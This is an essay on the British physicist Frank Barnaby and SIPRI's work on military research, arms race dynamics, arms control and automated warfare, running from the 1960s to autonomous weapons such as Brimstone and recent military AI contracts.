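# Frank Barnaby on military research, automated warfare and the limits of arms control

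## Who Frank Barnaby was and what he argued

Frank Barnaby (1927–2020) was a British nuclear physicist. In his twenties he worked at the laboratory that designs Britain's nuclear weapons, and he spent most of his later career writing about how to stop the arms race. From 1971 to 1981 he directed the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which publishes data on the world's weapons and military spending. He argued that military research keeps producing new weapons faster than governments can agree to limit them. He later argued that computerised weapons also threaten to take human judgement out of war.

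### From Aldermaston to Stockholm

Barnaby worked at the Atomic Weapons Research Establishment at Aldermaston from 1951 to 1957. He then moved to University College London, where he lectured and served on the scientific staff of the Medical Research Council, according to SIPRI's obituary. In September 1968 he became executive secretary of the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons and how to control them. According to the biographical note in the pamphlet *The Nuclear Future*, by Barnaby, Williams and Williams (1969), he was also studying how the growth of nuclear energy would affect relations between states, and above all whether it would spread nuclear weapons.

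In 1971 Barnaby succeeded the economist Robert Neild as director of SIPRI. His ten years there included many expert meetings on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. He was then a guest professor at VU University Amsterdam (1981–85), held a chair at the University of Minnesota in 1985, and in 1994 became a consultant on nuclear issues to the Oxford Research Group, a British security and disarmament organisation. The encyclopedia.com entry *Barnaby, Charles Frank* lists a dozen books from 1969 to 1996, including *The Automated Battlefield* (1986), his main work on computerised warfare.

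Barnaby's few years at Aldermaston are relevant to his argument. When he complained in 1969 that the experts who advise political leaders are often involved in the technology they advise on, he was describing a field he had worked in.

### The yearbooks and who wrote them

Sweden founded SIPRI in 1966 to commemorate 150 years of unbroken peace. The Swedish Parliament pays for it, but its staff and governing board are international. In Barnaby's time the board had members from Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia as well as Western Europe. SIPRI's main product was a yearbook on the world's arms races and the attempts to stop them, with tables of military spending, registers of the arms trade, chapters on new weapons and a long section on negotiations.

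SIPRI (1973), SIPRI (1975) and SIPRI (1976) all state that their information came only from open sources. These were journals, newspapers and annual reference works, which the institute employed press cutters to go through. The great merit of this method was that outsiders could check the figures, but it was weak where a government published little. In the 1974 yearbook, Ron Huisken, one of Barnaby's researchers, needed more than thirty pages to explain how one might estimate Soviet military spending.

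The yearbooks combine the staff's data with the director's argument, and the two are best considered separately. Under Neild, SIPRI (1970) had promised a "factual and balanced account" of a controversial subject. Barnaby's preface of February 1974 was more combative. He conceded the "harshness" of the institute's judgement on existing arms control measures and attributed it to a basic commitment to disarmament. SIPRI also issued illustrated booklets for the general public, including Barnaby (1975), *Nuclear Disarmament or Nuclear War?*. In a later booklet in the series, SIPRI described each yearbook as a record of vast increases in weaponry, "virtually unhampered by arms control agreements".

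Barnaby usually did not write the passages from 1970s SIPRI yearbooks that are commonly quoted as his. SIPRI (1974) lists the people responsible for preparing each chapter. Barnaby was responsible for three, on the main events of the year, the military lessons of the Middle East war of October 1973, and the debate on nuclear deterrence. His colleagues did the detailed work on two of the subjects most closely associated with him, automated warfare and the failings of treaties. John Stares and Carl Erik Tottie prepared the chapter on the automated battlefield, and Jozef Goldblat prepared the whole part on arms control and disarmament.

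A chapter under Barnaby's name can contain someone else's text. He was responsible for the 1975 yearbook's chapter on the spread of nuclear weapons, but Benjamin Sanders, a visitor from the International Atomic Energy Agency, wrote its section on strengthening international safeguards. The preface attributes the opinions in that section to Sanders.

The prefaces Barnaby signed and the chapters credited to him are best read as his own statements. He "directed and supervised" the other chapters, which are good evidence of what he thought worth publishing but weaker evidence of what he believed on any particular point.

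### The terms of the debate

Military research and development (military R and D) is the scientific and engineering work of inventing, designing and testing weapons before mass production. An arms race is a competition in which rival states keep adding to their weapons (a quantitative race) or improving their performance (a qualitative race).

The American submarine fleet of 1969 shows why the distinction matters, because a count of submarines would have shown no arms race. The United States had 41 submarines with 16 Polaris missiles each, and planned to refit 31 of them with a new missile, Poseidon. Each Poseidon would carry several warheads, each aimed at its own target, known as MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles).

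Deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening unacceptable damage in return. Between the superpowers it rested on a second-strike capability, which meant that enough weapons had to survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker's cities. *The Nuclear Future* clearly explains some odd conclusions that follow from this. Weapons aimed at cities help to keep the balance stable because they strengthen the threat of retaliation, while weapons accurate enough to destroy the other side's missiles in their silos upset it because they might make a first strike look attractive. A shield over a city also counts as destabilising if it works, because it weakens the other side's power to retaliate.

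Barnaby used this theory but did not trust it much. He pointed out that nobody knows how much damage a government would find unacceptable. He thought that each superpower built up its forces for a mixture of reasons and only afterwards justified the result as deterrence.

Arms control limits the number, type, testing or use of weapons by agreement but leaves states armed. Disarmament means abolishing weapons or reducing them deeply, and it is "general and complete" when it covers all states and all major weapons. Many diplomats of the period saw arms control as the first stage of disarmament, because they expected small agreements to build the trust needed for large ones. Barnaby disputed that view throughout his work at SIPRI.

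### Four linked claims

Barnaby never set out his case as a formal argument, but it comes down to four claims:

1. Military research produces new weapons without pause, whatever the state of diplomacy.
2. Rival states answer each new weapon with more or better weapons of their own.
3. Automation moves decisions in war from people to machines.
4. Treaties arrive late and limit the wrong things.

A race to improve the quality of weapons depends on a steady supply of inventions from the laboratories, because rivals can respond only to what has been invented. Each response gives the laboratories a new problem, which keeps the research going. The resulting weapons are faster and more complicated, leaving people less time to decide and more reason to hand decisions to computers. Because weapons change while diplomats are still negotiating, treaties tend to cover the previous generation of arms,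 or arms that generals had little interest in.

Barnaby's claims depend on one another to different degrees. Research alone would not cause an arms race if governments often chose not to respond to a rival's new weapon. Automation could also advance without any superpower rivalry, for instance because machines are cheaper than soldiers. The claim about treaties depends most on the others, since slow negotiation does little harm when technology is not changing.

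### The position in 1969

Most of this was in place before Barnaby went to Stockholm. The Fabian Society, a socialist research society affiliated to the British Labour Party, published *The Nuclear Future* in June 1969. Barnaby's co-authors were Alan Lee Williams, a Labour member of parliament, and Geoffrey Lee Williams, a lecturer in strategic studies. Encyclopedia.com lists the pamphlet as Barnaby's alone, which is probably fair for most of it. His byline is on the opening chapter, and theirs is on the closing one, about relations between East and West. The five chapters in between have no new byline, and the last of them uses the first person singular ("I feel").

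A better reason for attributing those middle chapters to Barnaby is that they contradict the ending. The sixth chapter calls for the rapid rejection of all proposals for a European nuclear force. In the seventh, the Williamses suggest that such a force could bind the Western alliance together and need not threaten peace. They also thought a greatly accelerated arms race was unlikely, while the chapters before theirs warn of one.

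Barnaby began by comparing the pace of military technology with that of arms control. He counted three revolutions in military technology in three decades: nuclear energy, intercontinental missiles, and systems of communication and control. The same period had produced four arms control treaties, three of which he called minor successes. He thought the fourth, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, was an achievement of some importance, but it had taken five years to negotiate. The earlier treaties had not slowed the arms race much either. After the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 stopped nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the United States conducted at least 30 a year underground. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit, but the Soviet Union reportedly tested a weapon that would come down before completing a full orbit.

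His main example of action and reaction was the anti-ballistic missile (ABM), designed to shoot down incoming warheads. If one superpower deploys such a system, the other adds offensive missiles to get through it, the first builds a heavier defence, and so on. Uncertainty makes the cycle worse because no one has tested the defence in war. Its owner assumes it will work badly and builds more, while the opponent assumes it will work well and overreacts. The opponent also prepares for the largest system the other side could build, rather than the one it has. Barnaby believed this had already happened once, when the United States developed MIRVs in response to the prospect of Soviet missile defences.

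Barnaby tried to explain why the United States would build Sentinel, a missile defense system that did not work and provoked the other side. American officials said that it would protect the country against a small Chinese attack, an accidental launch or a token strike in a crisis. Barnaby found none of this convincing. He argued that an attack by China would be suicidal, and that the risk of an accident from keeping nuclear-armed interceptors on constant alert was probably greater than the risks they insured against. He thought that electoral politics and pressure from the arms industry explained much of the decision, but not all of it. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, had resisted and lost. Protests by people living near the proposed sites led the government to move the missiles, but not to give them up. Barnaby concluded that once technology had made the weapons available, the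 forces set in motion led almost inevitably to their deployment, a process he called the momentum of technology.

That is an argument by elimination, so it is only as good as its list of rival explanations. A defender of Sentinel could reply that Barnaby had underrated the lobbyists or the voters. His description of how momentum builds is stronger. As a development proceeds, it draws in more subsidiary industries, institutions and interests, until their combined weight is too great for a government to resist. He compared it to the motor car, which by then supported so many other trades that nobody could have interfered with its production. On this account, lobbying becomes momentum when a project has been running long enough. The account also implies, and one can check, that governments should find it possible to stop a weapon soon after it proves feasible, and very hard later on.

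Barnaby concluded that political leaders must step in early, but he doubted that they would. He thought restraint was unpopular and that leaders seldom grasped what a weapon would do until it was too late to stop it easily. Their advisers also had a stake in the technology, and the decision might require expert knowledge of several subjects, which few people have.

Automation hardly figures in the pamphlet, and Barnaby made his general claim about machines and human judgement only later. He wrote that the computer running Sentinel would handle more data and have a greater capacity for making decisions than any earlier system, and that Sentinel's radar would give about ten minutes' warning of a missile. He also observed that an ABM system in a European country without nuclear weapons would have so little warning that no foreign ally could keep control of the nuclear warheads on the interceptors.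 His concern was that this loss of control would violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

His view of arms control changed as well. In 1969 he was critical but hopeful, writing that the political conditions for successful negotiations might now exist and that a simple freeze on missiles was the most likely first step. By February 1974, after the superpowers had held their Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) and signed the first agreements, he was unimpressed. In that year's SIPRI yearbook he granted that SALT had improved relations between some states, but wrote that it had brought no actual disarmament and that partial measures took up time diplomats could have spent negotiating disarmament.

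## How military research drives the arms race

In 1969 Barnaby explained why a weapons programme becomes hard to stop once many firms and officials depend on it. He said less about why finishing one weapon would lead to starting another. He and his colleagues at SIPRI developed that explanation during the 1970s, in scattered passages of the yearbooks.

### How one weapon leads to another

SIPRI (1972) pointed out that a major weapon often takes five to ten years or more to develop. A government that waits to see what its rival deploys will therefore be years behind. To avoid this, governments design against what a rival might have a decade later, and since nobody knows what that will be, their planners assume something close to the worst.

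In a 1967 speech that Frank Blackaby quoted at length in SIPRI (1981), Robert McNamara admitted that he had ordered missiles in response to the Soviet Union's capacity to develop and produce them. When he became Secretary of Defense in 1961, the Soviet Union had very few intercontinental missiles, but it had the factories and the knowledge to build many more. He had no evidence that it planned to, but he ordered a large build-up of land-based Minuteman and submarine-based Polaris missiles as insurance. He later conceded that with better information the United States would not have needed so many, and he thought the build-up must have affected Soviet plans.

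Barnaby later widened his list of the interests behind new weapons. In his introduction to SIPRI (1979), he expanded "military-industrial complex" to "military-industrial-bureaucratic-academic complex", because military budgets also supported large government departments and a good deal of university research. A design team needs its next project before it has finished the current one, and Barnaby observed that new naval missiles were arriving so quickly that some were out of date before deployment. The United States developed the Condor, by his account an excellent air-to-ship missile, but never deployed it because the Harpoon had superseded it. In SIPRI (1980), he added that some governments export weapons partly to recover their development costs. The buyers' neighbours then have new weapons to respond to.

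The response is usually a countermeasure, as in Barnaby's example of missile defences. In SIPRI's 1974 yearbook, John Stares and Carl Erik Tottie suspected that this cycle was especially fast in automated warfare, because automatic systems rely on electronics to gather information about the enemy and guide weapons to their targets. When one side builds an electronic device, the other develops an electronic countermeasure, and the first replies with a counter-countermeasure.

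Radar-aimed anti-aircraft guns are a simple example. The radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes from an aircraft. The aircraft's owner fits a jammer, which drowns the echoes in noise on the same frequency. The radar's designers then make the radar hop unpredictably between frequencies. The jammer's designers must either spread their noise over a wider band, which weakens it at any one frequency, or add a receiver that can follow the hops. Each step costs far less than a new gun or aircraft, so there is little reason to delay it. A laboratory can go through several of these steps without an enemy, since the engineers who designed a radar are well placed to work out how to jam it.

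The cycle is slower and easier to see with heavy equipment. The 1972 yearbook reprinted part of a US Defense Department study that described the American M-47 and M-48 tanks as the response to the Soviet T-34/85, and the M-60 as the response to the T-54 series. The department expected the Soviet Union to respond to the next American tank, the MBT-70, within two years of its reaching Europe, but the United States cancelled the MBT-70 before it got there.

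Barnaby thought nuclear warheads could create demand for further research even if no rival prompted it. In the 1980 yearbook he wrote that many new developments led to calls for more refinement, stricter safety rules and changes to the missiles that carried the warheads. All of these required more nuclear tests, which he described as a never-ending series.

Barnaby believed that governments adapted their nuclear strategy to weapons that researchers had already developed. By 1979 American officials were putting more emphasis on counterforce, which means aiming nuclear weapons at the enemy's missiles and other military targets rather than at cities. Barnaby argued that nothing about deterring the Soviet Union had changed. Laboratories had produced missiles accurate enough for counterforce, he said, and "policies have to be adapted to justify this deployment". This is his strongest claim that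 research drives the arms race, because it reverses the usual order, in which governments decide what weapons they need and then ask engineers to build them.

### What SIPRI measured

SIPRI's best evidence was on spending. Randall Forsberg, an American on its staff, prepared the 1972 yearbook's study of the resources governments devoted to military R and D. She counted all research that defence ministries paid for, plus research that other departments officially funded for military purposes. Her figures covered 22 countries, nearly all Western and industrialised. The Soviet Union and its allies published nothing comparable.

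Forsberg estimated that the world spent $15–16.5 billion a year on military R and D during the 1960s, and that the United States and the Soviet Union accounted for almost 85 per cent of it. Britain, France, China and West Germany together spent about $2 billion. All other countries combined spent 3 or 4 per cent of the total.

The Soviet part of this estimate is weak. Forsberg assumed that the Soviet Union divided its military budget in roughly the same way as the United States, which implied a research effort three-fifths to three-quarters as large. She compared the weapons each country had under development between 1960 and 1968 and found the American programme larger and technically more advanced. That comparison supports her ranking of the two countries, but it cannot confirm the dollar figure.

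The American figures are much firmer, and they show a less steady pattern than one might expect from an unstoppable process.

| Period | US military R and D per year (billions of dollars, 1963 prices) | Share of US military spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1955–59 | 4.8 | 9.8% |
| 1960–64 | 7.6 | 14.8% |
| 1965–69 | 7.5 | 11.5% |
| 1970 | 6.6 | 11.3% |
| 1971 (budgeted) | 6.4 | 11.3% |

American spending on military research more than doubled in real terms between 1955 and 1960. Forsberg attributed much of the later increase to the launch of the first Soviet satellite in October 1957 and the resulting fear of a "missile gap". Spending then levelled off, and it fell after 1968. She suggested that research had already taken as large a share of the military budget as it could. The civilian space programme had also grown, from about $0.7 billion in 1960 to $6 billion in 1965, giving many of the same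 companies and engineers other work. Later, the Vietnam War and inflation left less room for growth. In all these explanations, research spending depends on events and budgets outside the laboratory.

Forsberg did not think the plateau meant that the arms race had slowed, because a constant budget of that size could still pay for a steady supply of new weapons. She thought rapid advances would continue unless governments cut military R and D by about half to two-thirds. If all military R and D stopped, she wrote, factories could still replace existing weapons and add to their numbers, but the race to produce new and more dangerous ones would end. Her argument is convincing, but it shows only that a qualitative arms race needs research, not that research causes one.

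Forsberg's figures also imply that research could be the source of the technological arms race in only a handful of countries. Countries with larger military budgets spent a larger share of them on research, and she estimated that a country needed to spend about 10–15 per cent to develop and build a full range of modern weapons for itself. In the 1960s the United States and Britain averaged about 13 per cent, Sweden 10 per cent and France 9 per cent, while the countries with the smallest military budgets averaged less than half of one per cent. Most governments therefore took part in the arms race by buying weapons.

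### Medicine, scientists and Star Wars

Barnaby used comparisons with civilian research to show what the arms race cost. In 1975 he and Ron Huisken edited *Arms Uncontrolled* for SIPRI (reissued as Barnaby and Huisken, 2013). According to The New York Review of Books, the book used SIPRI's earlier study of the arms trade in a wider examination of the world arms race. Its best-known comparison, given in the summary on the reading site Literal, is that the world spent less than a quarter as much on medical research as on military R and D. The ratio depends on what counts as medical research, and especially on whether that includes drug companies' own spending. Even if the comparison is right, it is evidence about governments' priorities and has no bearing on whether research causes arms races.

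The number of scientists involved is less certain. In a 1976 newspaper report, *Improved weapons raise risk of war*, Wilson gave a SIPRI estimate of about 400,000 scientists and engineers in military R and D. The publisher's description of a later SIPRI book by Turner puts the proportion at more than one in four of the world's research scientists and engineers. The article *Science and war* repeats a common estimate of between a quarter and a half. The wide range suggests that people were counting different things.

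Forsberg inferred from spending figures, not from a count of scientists, that the military employed a large proportion of the world's research workers. Dividing total spending by the average cost of employing a scientist gives a headcount. Her world total for the 1960s divided by 400,000 comes to roughly $37,500 to $41,000 a head, including equipment and support staff, which is plausible for the period. But a headcount calculated from the budget is not independent evidence. Military work took 53 per cent of the US government's research spending in 1967, but this figure does not show its share of American scientists, because companies also paid for a great deal of research themselves.

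Barnaby later used the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) as an example of how military programmes attract scientists. SDI, which critics called Star Wars, was the American programme to develop defences against ballistic missiles. In *British Research and Star Wars*, Barnaby estimated that the British government would spend £4.6 billion on R and D in 1987, with 52 per cent going to military work and 21 per cent to other government departments. That left about £1.2 billion for researchers outside government. In December 1985 Britain had signed an agreement to take part in SDI, and the defence minister, Michael Heseltine, had predicted $1.5 billion of business. Barnaby wrote that this looked like "manna from heaven" to research groups close to disbanding.

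On this account, scientists may work on a weapon without being enthusiastic about it, because they are short of money and a military programme has some to offer. The example is weaker as evidence that such programmes capture a country's science, because little of the money arrived. Barnaby put the total at about $30 million, 2 per cent of Heseltine's figure. A government answer in Hansard (1987) estimated that the SDI research awards already made to the Ministry of Defence would employ the equivalent of about 100 full-time scientific or engineering staff that year.

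### Was there a race at all?

In 1974 the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter challenged the idea that the superpowers were racing. His *Foreign Policy* article *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* compared the forecasts of Soviet missile numbers that American defence secretaries had given Congress in the 1960s with the numbers the Soviet Union later deployed. In most cases even the top of the forecast range was too low. Meanwhile, American spending on strategic nuclear forces had dropped far below its late-1950s level. Wohlstetter concluded that a country that kept underestimating its rival while cutting its own budget could hardly be in an arms race driven by worst-case fears.

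This seriously weakens the idea that planners always assume the worst. McNamara's decision of 1961 fits that idea, but the forecasts of the following decade do not. Wohlstetter's figures weaken the claim about quality less. American spending on military R and D was almost the same in the late 1960s as in the first half of the decade, and in those years the United States developed missiles with multiple warheads. Wohlstetter replied that new technology had often made nuclear forces safer, for instance by making missiles harder to destroy in a surprise attack, and that more accurate weapons allowed smaller warheads. Barnaby would have answered that accuracy also makes a first strike more tempting. Both effects are real, so it is not enough to show that research changes weapons without asking what each change does.

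Barry Buzan, a British scholar of international relations, offered a useful way of separating the possible causes in *An Introduction to Strategic Studies* (1987). He distinguished three models:

- **Action-reaction:** states arm because of what their rivals do or may do.
- **Domestic structure:** states arm because of pressures at home, such as the interests of companies, armed services and politicians.
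- **Technological imperative:** states arm because technology keeps advancing and they cannot afford to fall behind.

Buzan thought the models worked together. He traced the technological imperative to the general progress of science and industry, both civilian and military.

Barnaby drew on all three explanations without distinguishing them. The surge in American research after the Soviet satellite is a clear case of action and reaction. Domestic structure better explains some other weapons. Allan Krass, in his chapter of SIPRI's 1981 yearbook, mentioned the suggestion that the US Army was interested in weapons such as the Pershing II missile for military and bureaucratic reasons that had little to do with Soviet capabilities. The continual refinement of warheads is closest to a technological imperative, though the weapons laboratories also had an interest in more tests.

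### Who wanted accurate missiles?

Missile accuracy improved so much that it is a good test of whether research leads policy. According to Krass, half the warheads from the best American missiles would land within about 500 metres of the target in 1972, and within 200 metres by the end of the decade. In *Military Technology, Military Strategy and the Arms Race* (1986), Marek Thee, a Polish-born peace researcher in Oslo, defended a view close to Barnaby's. He saw military R and D as a driving force in its own right. In his account, large permanent teams steadily produce improvements, long development times commit governments years ahead, and strategy adjusts to the results.

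Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at Edinburgh, came to a different conclusion in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of missile guidance. He argued that missiles became more accurate because particular engineers and military officers wanted accuracy and persuaded others to pay for it, not through any natural course of technical progress. Airlines used related navigation equipment, but once it was accurate enough for their purposes they cared more about cost and reliability, and it developed in a different direction.

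Thee and MacKenzie could both have used an episode that Krass described. In 1970 General Ryan, the US Air Force chief of staff, said the service was pushing a programme to make its warheads powerful and accurate enough to destroy hardened targets. President Nixon denied that the programme existed, but Krass judged that later events proved Ryan right. Thee could say that weapons development was running ahead of official policy, and MacKenzie that the Air Force knew exactly what it wanted. MacKenzie's explanation is more informative here because it identifies who was pushing the programme and why. But Barnaby's political complaint still holds, since a weapon that the president denies developing is not under very good political control.

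Barnaby was inconsistent about whether political leaders control military research. In his foreword to the 1981 yearbook he described military science as "essentially out of the control of the political leaders". A few pages later, in his introduction, he wrote that better counterforce weapons might reflect a deliberate effort by each side to gain a superiority it could use politically, rather than "blind technological momentum". He was probably drawing on Krass, who thought the pattern of research in the 1970s was consistent with a deliberate policy on both sides. The two statements call for different remedies. If nobody is in charge of research, leaders need to take control of it, but if they already want what it produces, control will change nothing until their aims change.

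### What happened when the money fell

The end of the Cold War was close to the experiment Forsberg had imagined. In *Military research and development*, Arnett estimated that the world spent no more than $60 billion a year on military R&D in the mid-1990s, 50–55 per cent less in real terms than SIPRI's estimate for 1987. Most of the difference came from the former Soviet bloc, where the earlier figures were least reliable. But France, Italy, Sweden and the United States had also cut their spending by at least a quarter from Cold War peaks, and fewer projects were reaching production. In a later chapter, Arnett found that the decline continued in 1997.

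This is hard to reconcile with the idea that research drives the arms race whatever politicians do. The laboratories, companies and officials with an interest in new weapons still existed in 1990, but they could not prevent the cuts once the political rivalry had ended, though they may have limited them. American spending on military R and D fell far less than the Soviet threat that had justified it, and in the mid-1990s it was still more than eight times that of the nearest competitor.

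The evidence therefore supports a moderate version of Barnaby's claim. Political rivalry creates the demand for new weapons. Research then determines what rivals can build and how soon they must respond, while the people doing it gain reasons to keep it going. The evidence does not support his stronger claim of 1969, that deployment becomes almost inevitable once a weapon is available. The United States dropped both the Condor and the MBT-70 after years of development, although it later deployed another weapon for the same job in each case.

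Recent spending fits this moderate version. The US Defense Department requested about $143 billion for research, development, testing and evaluation in fiscal year 2025, and about $179 billion for 2026, including money from a separate budget bill. Even after adjusting for prices, which have roughly doubled since the mid-1990s, the United States alone now plans to spend more than Arnett's estimate for the whole world. The increase coincided with renewed rivalry with Russia and China.

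### When the research is civilian

Barnaby and Forsberg wrote about government-funded research, but much of the artificial intelligence that armed forces now want comes from companies that developed it for civilian customers. Forsberg had noticed an early form of this problem. She left out research that companies financed themselves on products with both military and civilian uses, such as computers and communications equipment, because she could not estimate how much of it they did in the hope of military sales. She thought the sums were large even compared with the bigger military research programmes.

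Commercial research budgets are much larger now. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $49 billion on R&D in 2024. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. That maximum is less than 0.5 per cent of Alphabet's 2024 R&D spending, so military demand can hardly be the main reason the company does the research. Buzan's broader version of the technological imperative explains this better than Barnaby's because it does not depend on military laboratories.

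Other parts of Barnaby's mechanism still apply. Armed forces must still pay to turn a general-purpose AI model into a weapon by connecting it to sensors and munitions, testing it and protecting it from interference. An enemy will look for ways to deceive it, which starts the same cycle of countermeasures that Stares and Tottie described. Companies that win military contracts may also come to depend on them. But Forsberg's thought experiment no longer works as she intended. If every government closed its military laboratories, civilian companies would go on improving the technology, and any government that changed its mind could buy it.

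## Automated warfare and the loss of human judgement

Barnaby feared that the weapons coming out of military laboratories would leave people with less and less to decide in war. *The automated battlefield*, Stares and Tottie's chapter in SIPRI's 1974 yearbook, had already set out in detail how that might happen. They wrote it soon after American troops left Vietnam, where the United States had tried out much of the equipment they described.

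### Four phases of an attack

Stares and Tottie divided an attack into four phases: finding and identifying the enemy, deciding what to do, firing the weapons, and checking the result, which they called impact monitoring. In ordinary combat, soldiers and officers carry out all four, but an army can automate one phase and leave the others to people. In a fully automated system, which nobody had built by 1974, sensors would find the enemy, computers would choose the response and fire the weapons, and the sensors would then report whether anything was still moving.

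The sensors of the time could detect people and vehicles but were poor at identifying them. The most common type picked up vibrations in the ground from people about 30 metres away or vehicles about 300 metres away. Others responded to sound, metal, engine sparks or exhaust fumes. Combining sensors gave more information. If a vibration sensor and an exhaust sensor both reacted, the source was a vehicle, and if a diesel-fume sensor did not, it was probably a light vehicle running on petrol. But no combination could show whose side anyone was on. A magnetic sensor gave the same signal for a soldier with a rifle as for a farmer with a spade. American engineers were working on devices to identify friendly troops, but Stares and Tottie doubted that an army could give one to every combatant, let alone to the civilian population.

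Most public criticism concerned the decision phase. Critics argued that faulty sensor data would lead the decision-maker, human or computer, to attack the wrong targets. They also thought that an army with only a calculated position for a moving target would be tempted to bomb the whole area. Stares and Tottie accepted that this may have happened, but replied that a live display could be a better basis for a decision than a late report from a scout. They also thought it was hard to program a computer to discard unimportant signals from thousands of sensors without discarding the signs of a surprise attack, because a surprise is something the programmers did not expect.

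### Igloo White

The United States ran Igloo White from 1967 to 1972 to stop troops and supplies moving down the Ho Chi Minh trail, a network of roads and paths through Laos into South Vietnam. The idea of an electronic "fence" went back to a 1966 proposal by the Jason group, scientists who advised the Pentagon and whom Kirkus Reviews later called "infamous". As Stares and Tottie described it, an attack went like this:

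1. Aircraft dropped sensors along the roads. Some hung in the trees by their parachutes, and others buried themselves in the ground with only an aerial showing.
2. A relay aircraft picked up the sensors' weak radio signals and passed them to a control centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand.
3. Computers at the centre printed out which sensors had reacted. When an assessment officer recognised the pattern of a moving target, he called up a map of the road on his screen, and the computer plotted the target's progress along it.
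4. The centre ordered an air strike. A computer aboard the aircraft, commonly an F-4 Phantom, guided it to the coordinates and released the bombs.
5. The sensors then showed whether anything was still moving, although silence could mean that the bombs had destroyed the sensors instead of the target.

Navigation was the weak point of the attack. A system of radio beacons called Loran could fix an aircraft's position to about half a nautical mile by day, but at night the error might exceed five. Because crews could not be sure of hitting a point, they needed less discriminate weapons that covered an area. One of the most widely used was the CBU-24 cluster bomb, which scattered 600 bomblets over a strip a kilometre long and 300 metres wide. Each bomblet threw out about 300 steel pellets, or some 180,000 for the whole bomb.

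The North Vietnamese soon learned to deceive the sensors. Water buffaloes carrying containers of petrol reportedly produced the same signals as tanks, because the fuel sloshed in the same way. A bag of urine hung nearby was enough to set off the "People Sniffer", which detected chemicals given off by the human body. A Pentagon official admitted in 1968 that the Americans usually captured a document explaining how to counter each new device within a few months. The control centre also received more information than it could handle. In 1972 some 600 North Vietnamese tanks appeared unexpectedly in South Vietnam, and Stares and Tottie thought that bulldozers working along the trail might have drowned out the tanks' signals.

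They concluded that Igloo White had apparently failed to detect, "let alone stop", large numbers of tanks, trucks and men. The failure was partly excusable because the United States had rushed the equipment into use without proper testing. But conditions were unusually favourable, since American aircraft controlled the sky and North Vietnam could do almost nothing to jam the radio signals.

### Westmoreland's battlefield

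In October 1969 General William Westmoreland, the US Army's chief of staff, predicted that within ten years battlefields would be under constant surveillance and the army could "destroy anything we locate" almost instantly.

Stares and Tottie did not expect this in the foreseeable future, at least on such a scale. They pointed out that Westmoreland himself had said armies would still need "the tactical decisions that only human judgement can provide". They expected armies to add separate pieces of automation to their existing forces and thought full automation would be feasible only in certain restricted areas.

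They also did not think that automation necessarily made war less discriminate. They argued that it might even improve an army's ability to tell one target from another where people and devices worked closely together, and that indiscriminate attacks are seldom cost-effective even in purely military terms. They were much more worried about systems that replaced human senses altogether. An automatic border defence, for instance, might fire by mistake in peacetime and hit a neighbouring country's troops.

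This was a sensible position, but Igloo White shows that it was incomplete. A person helped choose the targets, but he saw lines on a printout and a moving mark on a screen, and had no other way of knowing whether the mark was an army truck. Human involvement adds little judgement when all of the person's information comes from the machine.

### What Barnaby forecast

Barnaby returned to the subject after leaving SIPRI. In 1982 he wrote a chapter, "Microelectronics in War", for a book whose other chapters dealt with factories, jobs and the world economy. His book *The Automated Battlefield* followed in October 1986. According to Publishers Weekly's review, he believed that warfare could become completely automated within 20 or 30 years, with machines and computerised missiles fighting "with no direct human intervention".

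Judging by the Goodreads description of *The Automated Battlefield* (1986), the forecast rested on three developments: better surveillance, more intelligent missiles with more destructive conventional warheads, and the automation of command and communications. According to the bookseller Menrva Books (1987), armies also had a reason to send machines because weapons had become so lethal that people were less able, physically or psychologically, to face the battlefield.

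Like Barnaby, the Pentagon expected rapid progress, and in 1984 it wrote of launching "completely autonomous land, sea and air vehicles" on complex missions. *Moths to the Flame*, a 1990s book on computing, was more cautious and put capable, cheap fighting machines 30 to 50 years away. Its evidence that they would come included a 1983 test in which a stealth fighter flew itself from take-off to landing, avoided known radar sites and simulated dropping its bombs, with the pilot "merely along for the ride".

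Barnaby objected to automated war on practical and moral grounds. According to Publishers Weekly, his practical objection was that machines would have trouble distinguishing combatants from noncombatants. Stares and Tottie had shown that this is difficult because whether someone is a combatant depends on what that person is doing and intends to do, and a sensor can measure only physical signs of it.

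The reviewer quoted two phrases from the book's moral objection to automated warfare. Barnaby asked whether letting machines "kill humans with nonchalance and without regret" would bring an age of "new barbarism". He evidently thought that soldiers' reluctance to kill restrains war, and there is some support for this. Wilks (2019), lecturing on AI and war, cited Dave Grossman's book *On Killing* for the finding that many people who could not kill with a knife at two feet will do so with a rifle at two miles. If distance weakens this reluctance, a machine that selects the target might remove most of what is left, although long-range artillery and bombing had weakened it well before anyone automated them.

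Barnaby had noted in 1969 that Sentinel left little time to decide, and more accurate missiles made the problem worse. In another chapter of the 1974 yearbook, Goldblat observed that a country could protect its land-based missiles by having a computer launch them as soon as enemy missiles crossed the horizon. But nobody would then have time to find out whether the warning was false.

*There will always be another moonrise* explains that such a computer could never be infallible, because its designers cannot describe in advance every circumstance that might affect the judgement. The title alludes to an incident in 1960, when an American early-warning radar in Greenland registered the rising moon as a missile attack. People realised that the alarm was false partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time, which nobody had programmed the radar to take into account.

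### The forecast and the record

Barnaby's 20-to-30-year period ended between 2006 and 2016. By then some weapons already fitted the definition of an autonomous weapon that SIPRI and the Red Cross later adopted. Line of Defence's *Report identifies need for controls on autonomous weapons* (2021) gives that definition as any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without human intervention. One such weapon was Brimstone, a British missile that entered service in 2005. Its radar scans the ground for vehicles, and its computer compares them with stored signatures, picks the highest-priority target in view and attacks it. According to UST Media, its designers had in mind massed Soviet tanks crossing the North German Plain.

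Brimstone's later history went against the forecast. The missile could already select targets by itself, but British rules in Afghanistan required a person to choose each one, so the manufacturer added a laser seeker that let the crew mark the target. Its users wanted more human control on a battlefield full of civilians.

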